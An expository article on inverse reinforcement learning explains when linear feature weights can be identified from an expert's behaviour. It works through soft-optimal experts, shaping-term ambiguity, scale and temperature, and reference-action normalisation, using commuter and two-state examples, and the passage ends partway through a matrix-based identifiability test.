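# Recovering feature weights from expert behaviour: when a linear reward can be identified by inverse reinforcement learning, and what it takes to interpret one

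## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is a reward made of features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent, usually called the expert in the literature, may be a person, an animal or a machine. An observer assumes that the expert is trying to maximise some numerical reward, and tries to find that reward from a record of the expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

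Observers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a situation such as minutes spent or money paid. They then have to infer only a short list of weights. Each weight seems to measure how much the expert cares about one feature, but that interpretation first requires that the expert's behaviour determine the weight's value.

### A driver on the way to work

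A commuter drives to work every morning. At each junction, the driver's *state* is their location plus anything else that affects what happens next, such as the traffic. The *actions* are the roads the driver can take from there. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. For example, turning onto the motorway might give an 80% chance of a clear road and a 20% chance of a jam. A *policy* gives the probability that the driver takes each action in each state.

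The *reward function* r(s,a) gives the number the driver receives for taking action a in state s. For a commuter most of these numbers are negative, since driving takes time and money. The driver cares about the total over the whole trip, called the return, and so may accept a toll now to avoid a jam later. Many models also give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. States, actions, dynamics, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

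Now suppose an observer has months of the driver's GPS logs, the road map, the toll schedule and good traffic statistics, and lacks only the reward. This is the usual setup in IRL. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes the learner as knowing every part of the expert's decision process except the reward function.

### A reward made of features

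In the linear form, the reward is

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a).

Here φ(s,a) is the list of features, w is the list of *feature weights*, and k is the number of features. For the commuter, the features might be the minutes a stretch of road takes, the toll in dollars and the number of turns. Weights of −1, −2 and −0.5 describe a driver who would spend two extra minutes to save a dollar, and half a minute to avoid a turn. The *feature span* is the set of all weighted sums of the features. A driver who also cares about scenery has a reward outside the span of these three features, unless scenery is itself a weighted sum of them.

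Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivated the approach with highway driving. A good driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights for these factors, so demonstrating good driving is easier than specifying the weights.

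The linear form has a consequence that most of the later theory uses. Write the expected return of a policy π and substitute the linear reward:

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step of every trip. What remains, μ(π), is the list of *feature expectations*: the expected discounted total of each feature along the trajectories that the policy produces. (Abbeel and Ng wrote the argument for features of states alone and noted that features of states and actions cause no extra difficulty.)

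Suppose the commuter's only real decision comes at the first junction. We set γ = 1 because discounting hardly matters over half an hour. The motorway takes 18 minutes on a clear day and 28 in a jam. If there is a jam one day in five, it averages 20 minutes.

| Route | Expected minutes | Toll ($) | Turns | Expected return with w = (−1, −2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 3 | 2 | −20 − 6 − 1 = −27 |
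| Back streets | 24 | 0 | 8 | −24 − 0 − 4 = −28 |

Three numbers per route are enough to score it for this driver, or for any other whose reward lies in the span of the features. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal returns whatever the weights are. When the feature expectations differ, the gap in return between a policy and the expert's is at most the length of w times the distance between their feature expectations. An imitator that closely matches the expert's feature expectations is therefore guaranteed a return close to the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even if it never learns that function.

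### The soft-optimal expert

With these weights the motorway scores one point higher, so a perfect optimiser would take it every morning. Real commuters in the same observed state make different choices, but a model that predicts one action with certainty gives probability zero to a log that contains a single exception. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this problem statistical degeneracy in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

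The usual remedy is a *soft-optimal* expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The measure of randomness is the entropy of the policy, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the expert always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. The expert maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)))],

where the *temperature* λ sets how much the randomness is worth. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards, counting both the reward and the later entropy bonuses. In each state the expert then picks the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus λ times the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/λ + a constant, or

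π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

Actions with higher values Q(s,a) are more likely, and every action has a nonzero probability. The values satisfy the recursion Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state and V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ) is a smoothed version of the maximum. This recursion has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, so a given reward leads to exactly one soft-optimal policy. It is harder to recover the reward from the policy, which is the task of inverse reinforcement learning.

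At λ = 1 the commuter takes the motorway on about 73 per cent of mornings. At λ = 0.1 the commuter almost never takes the back streets, and at λ = 10 the two routes are nearly equally likely. The policy depends only on the ratio Q/λ, so doubling all the weights and the temperature λ together leaves the observed behaviour unchanged. Theorists commonly fix λ in advance for this reason. Kang (2026) sets it to 1 in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

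Most identification theory assumes a soft-optimal expert because such an expert gives away much more. A perfect optimiser's choice of the motorway shows that its value is at least as high as that of the alternative, and stops there. A soft-optimal driver's frequencies show by how much it is higher. Taking logarithms of the policy formula for two actions a and b gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b),

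so every pair of actions supplies an equation where the perfect optimiser supplied only an inequality. The price is that the analysis now leans on the exact shape of the expert's randomness. If the commuter takes the back streets on 27 per cent of mornings because a child needs dropping at school on those days, the formula will still turn the 27 per cent into a difference in value.

A reward, or a weight, is *identifiable* if the expert's behaviour fixes it uniquely. Anyone claiming identifiability has to specify whether this holds exactly or only up to an added constant. Rawat and Rust frame identifiability as the question of whether one can invert the map from the reward, dynamics and discount factor to the policy. The definition assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, as if from endless data, so more logs of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification. The commuter's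 single decision, for example, does not identify the weights. The 73 per cent implies that the motorway is better by one point, which gives one equation in three unknown weights. Weights of −1, −1 and 0 also satisfy it, and they describe a driver who minds spending a dollar half as much and does not mind turning at all.

### Where the problem came from

Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell had already observed there that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a small set of states, they could treat the reward as a table with one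 entry per state. A table cannot cover a potentially infinite set, so to keep the search small they made the reward a linear function of given features. This leaves finitely many unknowns and turns the search into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Many rewards can still fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". As a heuristic, they preferred the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

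Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance instead of finding the true reward. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. When no weights leave the expert more than a small margin ahead, some mixture of the policies found has nearly the expert's feature expectations and, by the argument above, earns nearly the expert's return. The weights are used only to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

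Margin methods suit an expert whose behaviour is the best available. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the routes of real drivers, whose data it describes as noisy and imperfect, so it uses a probability distribution over routes instead. Many distributions reproduce the driver's feature expectations. The paper chooses the one with the greatest entropy, on the principle that it assumes the least beyond the data. Under this distribution, a route's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, and each weight is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the match on its feature. The weights are fitted by repeatedly simulating a driver and correcting the mismatches. For example, if the simulated driver pays more in tolls than the real one, the weight on tolls is made more negative before the next simulation.

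Rawat and Rust explain that this first version favoured risky routes because it counted the randomness of the whole trajectory, including the part that comes from traffic and not from the driver. In 2010 Ziebart and others replaced it with a version that uses *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the choices. This version yields exactly the soft-optimal policy given above. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

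Economists had reached the same formula long before. John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus manager replaces engines is the founding example of *dynamic discrete choice*, a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions. In Rust's model, every action carries an extra payoff that only the decision-maker sees, such as satisfying a craving for coffee on the way. The decision-maker always takes the best action after counting these private payoffs. If the payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look random to an observer and follow the exponential formula exactly.

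Kang proves that when the Gumbel payoffs have mean zero and unit scale, and λ = 1, the two models have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over trajectories, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. The models differ in how they explain the person's behaviour. Rawat and Rust, the latter of whom wrote the bus study, remark that from an economist's standpoint it is unclear why anybody should value randomness for its own sake, and hidden payoffs seem to them a more natural explanation. The choice of explanation does not affect identification, and theorems from either field hold in the other. Economists, too, often write the reward as a weighted sum of known functions.

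### Two reasons for wanting the reward

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes two uses of the method. An observer can infer the reward in order to derive a policy and so acquire the expert's skill, or can seek to learn the reward for its own sake.

Route recommendation in Google Maps is mostly of the first kind. Rawat and Rust describe it as the largest published application of IRL, with a reward of 360 million parameters that was fitted to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. If two different rewards recommend the same good routes on the same roads, it doesn't matter to the traveller which one the system uses. Copying requires matching the expert's behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng's argument shows that this is possible without identifying the reward.

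The second kind resembles a study that Rawat and Rust describe from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners want and computed how they would behave under tax rates that nobody had tried. Two rewards that fit past behaviour equally well may predict different behaviour under a new tax rate, though Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are the same under all such rewards. The same problem can affect *transfer*, the use of a recovered reward under different dynamics or a different discount factor. It can also affect the simplest use, reading the weight on tolls to learn how much a driver minds paying them. An observer can read that weight only if the driver's behaviour rules out the other values it could have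 taken.

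## What do an expert's actions leave undetermined about the reward?

If an observer assumes nothing about the form of the reward, many rewards will fit the expert's behaviour, even when the observer knows the expert's exact policy in every state, the transition dynamics and the discount factor. Skalse (2025) explains informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing. How much remains undetermined depends on how the expert chooses actions. A perfect optimiser's behaviour leaves the reward nearly undetermined, while a soft-optimal expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, provided that the observer knows the temperature λ.

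### An expert who always takes the best action

A perfect optimiser's choice shows only that no other action has a higher value. Any constant reward, including zero, is consistent with every such choice because it gives all actions the same value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, exclude these cases by assuming that the expert sometimes takes each action that is tied for best, so an action the expert never takes must be worse. This assumption still allows many other rewards, such as the true reward divided by a million, which ranks all policies in the same order.

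The rewards that fit a perfect optimiser have an explicit formula, which *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting it becomes

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s,a)·1[the expert never takes a in s],

where V is any function of the state, A is any function that is never negative, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. To see why, let V(s) be the value of state s. An action that the expert takes must be worth exactly V(s), so r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s). An action that the expert avoids may fall short of V(s) by any amount A(s,a). With n states, k actions and one action taken in each state, V contributes n free numbers and A contributes n(k−1). Together they are as many as the reward has entries, so the policy does not fix a single one of them.

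The expert's policy is optimal for a linear reward with weights w if w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π, where μ is the list of feature expectations. If two weight vectors satisfy these inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the solutions form a cone with its tip at zero. When the expert's policy is strictly better than every alternative, a small enough change to any weight reverses none of the inequalities, so the cone has some width in every direction.

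Take a commuter who always chooses the motorway (20 minutes, $3, 2 turns) over the back streets (24 minutes, no toll, 8 turns). The motorway's features minus those of the back streets are (−4, 3, −6), so the weights must satisfy

−4w₁ + 3w₂ − 6w₃ ≥ 0.

Even if the observer knew that a minute counts for −1 and a turn for −0.5, the weight on a dollar could be anything above −2.33. The driver might mind a dollar as much as two and a third minutes, might not mind it at all, or might enjoy paying. If the driver could also take a ring road that takes 23 minutes, costs $1 and has 5 turns, but still chose the motorway, the lower limit would move from −2.33 to −2.25. Each rejected route can shrink the cone, but a finite number of them will not usually reduce it to a single line.

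### Why a good copy does not reveal the weights

Abbeel and Ng show that an imitator who closely matches the expert's feature expectations performs nearly as well as the expert under every weight vector up to a given length. The imitator's success is therefore no evidence about which weight vector is the expert's.

The projection method, the simpler of their two algorithms, shows this. In each round it sets the weights equal to the expert's feature expectations minus those of the best mixture of policies so far, so the weights measure how the copy still differs from the expert. If the copy pays too much in tolls but otherwise matches the expert, the next weight vector penalises tolls and gives minutes and turns zero weight, however much the expert dislikes sitting in traffic. As the copy improves, the weights shrink towards zero.

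An algorithm that has to return one weight vector therefore needs a rule for choosing it. Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin rule limits the weight vector to length one. When the back streets are the only alternative, the margin is widest in the direction (−4, 3, −6), which is about (−0.51, 0.38, −0.77) when scaled to length one. These weights describe a driver who likes paying tolls, because the toll weight is positive. The result also depends on the units. If the observer records tolls in cents, the direction becomes (−4, 300, −6), and the toll weight is far larger than the other two.

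The maximum-entropy rule of Ziebart and colleagues determines the distribution over routes, but not necessarily the weights. For a commuter who takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings, any weights with −4w₁ + 3w₂ − 6w₃ = 1 give the right distribution. A fitting procedure that starts from zero and repeatedly corrects the mismatch in features moves only along the direction (−4, 3, −6), and stops at about (−0.07, 0.05, −0.10). These weights reproduce the 73 per cent, but again describe a driver who enjoys tolls. A different starting point would lead to different weights.

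Newer work applies the selection rule to policies instead. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. They propose a criterion that selects an "average" among the resulting policies. This may be a sensible way to act under ambiguity, but it does not identify the expert's reward.

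### One free number per state

For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the first term on the right but not V, which is the value function of the unknown reward. One might hope that the policy at least restricts V, but Cao and colleagues prove that it does not. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

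r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The proof is short. Pick any v, define r by this formula, and try v as the value function. The value of each action is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

The value of a state is the smoothed maximum of its Q-values, λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ), which equals v(s) + λ log Σ_b π(b|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the second term is zero and the value is v(s). So v satisfies the recursion for the value function of r, and because that recursion has only one solution, v is that value function. The soft-optimal policy for r is then exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which equals π(a|s). The argument needs every action to have positive probability, which soft-optimality ensures.

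Cao and colleagues also explain the result intuitively by counting. A reward on n states and k actions has nk entries. The policy gives k−1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. On a map with 100 junctions and four roads out of each, perfect knowledge of the policy gives 300 equations for 400 unknowns.

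This is still a large improvement on the perfect optimiser, whose formula contains a shortfall A(s,a) for each avoided action that could be any non-negative number. Here the known quantity λ log π(a|s) replaces that shortfall. Kang traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives an odd but valid solution, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this log-policy as a stand-in for the true reward. Under this reward, the future has no bearing on the expert's choices, and the expert likes each action in proportion to the logarithm of how often they take it. A commuter with this reward turns on to the motorway because they like doing so, not because it leads to work. The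 commuter's behaviour on the existing roads cannot rule out this explanation.

### Moving a reward through time

Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal expert differ by a *shaping term*, v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the additions cancel along a trajectory. Over a whole trip they sum to

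(v(s₀) − γv(s₁)) + (γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂)) + … = v(s₀),

which depends only on where the trip starts. The driver cannot change this amount by driving differently.

Shaping can move a payoff from one moment to another. Suppose the motorway toll is three dollars and each dollar counts for −2 points, for a total of −6. Under one reward, the driver loses 6 points on entering the motorway. Under a second, the driver loses nothing on entering and 6/γ points on exiting, one step later. The two losses are equal when discounted back to the junction, so the driver takes the motorway equally often under both rewards. The second reward equals the first plus a shaping term, with v equal to −6/γ on the motorway and zero everywhere else. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying problem as disentangling immediate rewards from future ones, since Q contains both.

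Some conclusions hold despite this ambiguity. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits, provided the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of both policies, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. They also show that one can predict how a soft-optimal agent would behave after losing some of its options, such as which route a commuter would take if the city closed their usual turning.

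Observing the expert under different dynamics can help to separate two rewards that produce the same behaviour under the original ones. Suppose a new slip road lets drivers leave the motorway just before the exit. A driver who takes the loss at the exit now has a reason to use it, while a driver who took the loss at the entrance does not.

In a continuing problem, if v has the same value c in every state, the shaping term is (1−γ)c for every action, which adds only a harmless constant to the reward. Soft-optimal behaviour is the same whatever this constant is, so behaviour alone can identify the reward at best up to a constant.

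For a soft-optimal expert in a fixed environment, shaping is the only source of ambiguity in the reward once λ is known. The penalties on actions that the expert never takes can also vary if the expert is a perfect optimiser.

### Scale and temperature

The theorem treats λ as known. Dividing its formula by λ gives

r(s,a)/λ = log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ − γE[v(s′)]/λ,

so the policy determines r/λ, up to shaping, and never r by itself. For a linear reward, behaviour can fix at most w/λ. Setting λ to 1, as van der Laan and colleagues also do, therefore means measuring rewards and weights in units of the temperature.

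Setting λ = 1 is convenient but makes weights hard to compare between people. Suppose an analyst does this for two drivers and obtains weights on tolls of −2 and −4. The second driver may care twice as much about money. Or the two may have the same preferences and the second may choose more consistently, in which case the second driver's weights on minutes and turns would also be doubled. Ratios of weights within one driver avoid this problem because λ cancels. If the weights are otherwise identifiable, a finding that a driver would spend two minutes to save a dollar holds for any λ.

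A perfect optimiser has no temperature that could offset a change in the scale of the weights, but its actions still don't determine that scale, because every positive multiple of a weight vector in the cone is also in the cone.

### What other kinds of data would leave open

Besides watching demonstrations, an observer could learn about the reward by asking the driver which of two trips was better. Skalse and colleagues compare such sources of evidence by working out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even if the data were unlimited. They let the reward depend on the next state as well, which adds an ambiguity to behavioural data, because one can raise the reward for arriving in one state and lower it for another so that the average stays the same. The table applies to rewards of the form r(s,a), which don't have this ambiguity, and to observers who know how noisy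 the choices and comparisons are.

| What the observer knows perfectly | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The value Q(s,a) of every action | Nothing |
| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping terms |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy | Shaping terms, and rewards in states the expert cannot reach |
| Every optimal action in every state | Shaping terms, and a penalty of any positive size on each worse action |
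| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, however short | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | At most shaping terms with the same v at every starting state, and rewards in unreachable states |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | As in the row above, and scale |
| Exact rankings of any two stretches of behaviour | Scale, and in some environments much more |

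The soft-optimal row also covers what Skalse and colleagues call a Boltzmann-rational expert, which randomises its current action but values each action as if every later choice would be optimal. So the shaping ambiguity arises under both models of noisy choice.

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons are more informative than exact ones. In the noisy model, the probability of preferring one stretch of behaviour to another depends on the difference between their returns. Comparing a single step with an empty stretch, which earns nothing, gives

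r(s,a) = λ log(p/(1−p)),

where p is the probability of preferring the step. An exact ranking would reveal only whether r(s,a) is positive. But the formula gets its precision from an assumed shape of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a difference in this way. It also needs comparisons that people may find strange, such as one second of driving against nothing at all.

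Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Most of these sources are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Exact rankings are the main exception, because they do not show how much better one outcome is than another. A driver may prefer a clear motorway to the back streets, and the back streets to a jammed motorway. That ranking does not determine whether the driver should take the motorway when it has a 20 per cent chance of being jammed.

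Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out rewards that the other allows. In a single fixed environment, however, most sources leave similar ambiguity, and the researchers consider data from several environments more promising.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually remove the shaping freedom by choosing a reference action in each state and setting its reward to zero. Call it a₀. Putting r(s,a₀) = 0 into the theorem's formula gives

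v(s) = γE[v(s′) | s,a₀] − λ log π(a₀|s).

Each state has one such equation, so there are as many equations as unknowns. Because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The formula then gives the reward of every other action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the reference action is replacing the engine, according to Kang.

The reward is unique only because of the convention. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, some reward fits the policy and gives the reference action zero. Behaviour therefore cannot contradict the assumption, and a good fit is not evidence for it. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction".

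The commuter example shows how much the recovered rewards depend on the choice of reference action. Suppose λ = 1 and the driver has only one way to continue once on a route. That single action must be the reference action and earn zero, so the whole difference between the routes is assigned to the choice at the junction, including any toll the driver pays at the exit. If the back streets are the reference action at the junction, choosing the motorway earns +1. If the motorway is the reference, choosing the back streets earns −1. The same 73 per cent could therefore lead one analyst to report that the driver likes the motorway and another to report that the driver dislikes the back streets.

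Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. Each choice selects a different reward from the same set. For instance, requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero gives the commuter +0.5 for the motorway and −0.5 for the back streets.

With outside knowledge, the convention can become a factual claim. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option may reasonably have zero immediate reward. If that is true in every state, the method recovers the real reward in units of λ. Otherwise, the error can spread to the other actions through the value of future states. An analyst who moved the toll to the entrance in this way would wrongly predict that nobody uses the new slip road to avoid it.

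Using a short list of features also narrows the set of possible rewards, because a shaping term may not be a linear combination of those features. The list is an assumption that the expert's behaviour can contradict, unlike the choice of a reference action.

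## When does one expert's behaviour fix the feature weights?

A soft-optimal expert's behaviour fixes the feature weights when no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term on the states the expert can reach. If some combination is a shaping term, adding any multiple of it to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The condition depends on the features, the transition dynamics and the discount factor, so an analyst can check it before collecting data.

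### Where the feature span meets the shaping terms

Suppose that two weight vectors, w and w + u, lead to the same soft-optimal policy. Their rewards then differ by a shaping term, so there is some function v of the state for which

u·φ(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Conversely, if u·φ is a shaping term, adding u to the weights leaves the policy unchanged. The unidentified directions are therefore exactly the vectors u for which u·φ is a shaping term, and the weights are identifiable when the only such vector is u = 0.

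*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) describes the same condition geometrically. A reward assigns a number to each state-action pair, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The rewards that preserve the expert's behaviour form a flat set through the true reward, and the feature span is another flat set. The rewards that remain possible are the points in both sets.

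The condition can fail in two ways. First, the features may be linearly dependent, as when an analyst records driving time in both minutes and hours. Some nonzero u then gives u·φ = 0, which is the shaping term with v = 0. The reward may still be unique, but the weights are not. The same problem arises in regression, and an analyst can detect it by inspecting the features. Second, the features may be linearly independent, but some combination of them may equal a nonzero shaping term. This failure is specific to choices over time, and an analyst needs to know the dynamics as well as the features to detect it.

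The restriction to reachable states matters because an expert who never visits a state provides no evidence about rewards there. If the only toll is on a bridge that the driver cannot reach, the driver's behaviour does not determine the weight on tolls. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so the set of reachable states depends on the starting point and the dynamics but not on the weights.

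If features were chosen at random, identification would probably be common. On the earlier map with 100 junctions, shaping terms span 100 of the reward's 400 dimensions, and ten features span at most ten. Random subspaces of these sizes meet only at zero. But analysts often record both an event and its consequence, such as entering the motorway and being on it. The dynamics connect these features, so a weighted sum of them can be a shaping term.

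The condition is harder to meet when the expert makes only a single decision. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds soft-optimally to another player's fixed strategy, and notes that an observer needs the player to have at least d + 1 actions to recover d weights. Recovering the commuter's three weights would therefore require at least four routes, rather than two.

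If the flat sets do not intersect, no weights on these features explain the behaviour, so the feature list is wrong or the expert is not soft-optimal in the assumed way.

A hard limit on behaviour can leave more directions of the feature weights unidentified. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that identification up to shaping fails whenever such a limit is binding. Suppose an employer caps a driver's average spending on tolls, and the driver would otherwise spend more. The driver then behaves like an unconstrained driver who dislikes tolls more, so an observer who doesn't know whether the cap binds learns only an upper bound on how much the driver dislikes tolls.

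### Why the constant can drop out

Without features, behaviour fixes a reward at best up to an added constant, whether or not the process ends. But if the feature span contains no constant reward other than zero, two different rewards in the span cannot differ by a constant, because their difference would also be in the span. An observer who knows λ, and knows the reward up to a constant, then knows it exactly. Shehab and colleagues note that exact recovery is possible in this case but not guaranteed, since the span may still contain some other shaping term.

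The missing constant comes from the feature list, not the expert's behaviour. Suppose minutes, tolls and turns are all zero once the commuter has parked at work. Every reward in the span is then zero for being parked, which sets the level for everything else. If the commuter enjoys being parked at work, the true reward lies outside the span. Adding an intercept (a feature equal to 1 everywhere, as is common in regression) puts the constant back into the span, but behaviour cannot determine the intercept's weight.

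### Two places and two features

A two-state example shows how linearly independent features can still fail to fix the weights. An agent is in one of two places, L or R, and at every step it can move to the other place or stay. Moves never fail and the process never ends. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The first feature, "arrives in R", is 1 when the agent chooses R as its next place. The second, "is in R", is 1 when the agent is in R now.

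| Now → next | Arrives in R | Is in R | Shaping term with v(L) = 0, v(R) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L → L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L → R | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| R → L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R → R | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither feature is a multiple of the other, and no combination of them is a nonzero constant, because both are zero in the first row. But the last column, which is a shaping term, equals "is in R" minus half of "arrives in R", so the weights are not identifiable.

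The policy shows the same thing. The value of choosing R exceeds the value of choosing L by

Q(s,R) − Q(s,L) = w_arrive + γ(V(R) − V(L)).

From either place the agent has the same options with the same consequences, except that it also receives w_in for the current step if it is in R. So V(R) − V(L) = w_in. With λ = 1 the difference in Q is the log-odds of choosing R, which gives

log-odds of R = w_arrive + γ·w_in = w_arrive + 0.5·w_in.

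Perfect knowledge of the policy supplies this one equation for two unknowns. Three very different agents satisfy it with log-odds of 1, and all of them choose R with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1 per cent:

| w_arrive | w_in | Log-odds of R | What the weights seem to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Likes going to R, indifferent to being there |
| 0 | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Likes being in R |
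| 2 | −2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Likes going to R, dislikes being there |

Behaviour does not even determine the sign of w_in. The agent with weights (2, −2) gains 2 on choosing R and loses 2 one step later, which is discounted to 1. Its net gain from choosing R is therefore the same as for the other two agents. Adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the weights leaves behaviour unchanged. The equation depends on γ, so at γ = 0.9 behaviour would fix a different combination of the two weights.

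The observer does learn the value of w_arrive + 0.5·w_in, which is enough to predict what this agent will do in this environment. The model implies that the agent chooses R equally often from both places, so if the agent chose R 70 per cent of the time from L and 80 per cent from R, no weights on these two features would fit.

### Finding the unidentified directions with a matrix

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that doesn't require searching for a function v. It uses the *advantage* of each feature. Take the expected future total of the feature after action a in state s, and subtract the average of this total over the actions the expert might take in s. For tolls, the advantage of a road is how much more the driver can expect to pay after taking it than on average from that junction. Let A_φ(s,a) be the list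 of advantages, one for each feature. The test computes the matrix

H = (1/λ) Σₜ E[A_φ(sₜ,aₜ) A_φ(sₜ,aₜ)ᵀ],

which has one row and one column per feature. The unidentified directions are the kernel of H, meaning the vectors u with Hu = 0.

To see why, multiply H by u on both sides:

uᵀHu = (1/λ) Σₜ E[(u·A_φ(sₜ,aₜ))²].

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. So u is in the kernel exactly when the reward u·φ has zero advantage wherever the expert may go, meaning that no action there gives a higher expected discounted sum of this reward than any other. Let V(s) be that expected sum from state s. If all actions are equally good, then u·φ(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s), so u·φ is the shaping term with v = V. Conversely, the discounted sum of a shaping term is v at the starting state whatever the agent does, so its advantage is zero.

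A feature's advantage divided by λ is the rate at which the log-probability of an action rises with the feature's weight. A vector u is in the kernel if changing the weights along u changes none of the action probabilities.

The entries of H depend on w because the expert's policy enters the averages, but the kernel of H is the same for every w, since whether u·φ is a shaping term does not depend on w. An analyst can therefore find the kernel by computing H at any convenient weights. Setting them all to zero gives an expert who chooses uniformly at random, and any direction that is unidentified for this expert is unidentified for every soft-optimal expert in the same environment.

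In the example with L and R, let p be the probability of choosing R. Choosing R instead of L brings one extra arrival now and doesn't change the expected number later, because the agent chooses R with the same probability from both places. Subtracting the average gives "arrives in R" an advantage of 1 − p for choosing R and −p for choosing L. Choosing R also brings one extra step of being in R, but a step later, so the advantages of "is in R" are half as large: 0.5(1 − p) and −0.5p. The list A_φ is therefore always a multiple of (1, 0.5). The average square of the multiplier is p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at p = 0.731, so each decision contributes

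0.197 × [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.25],

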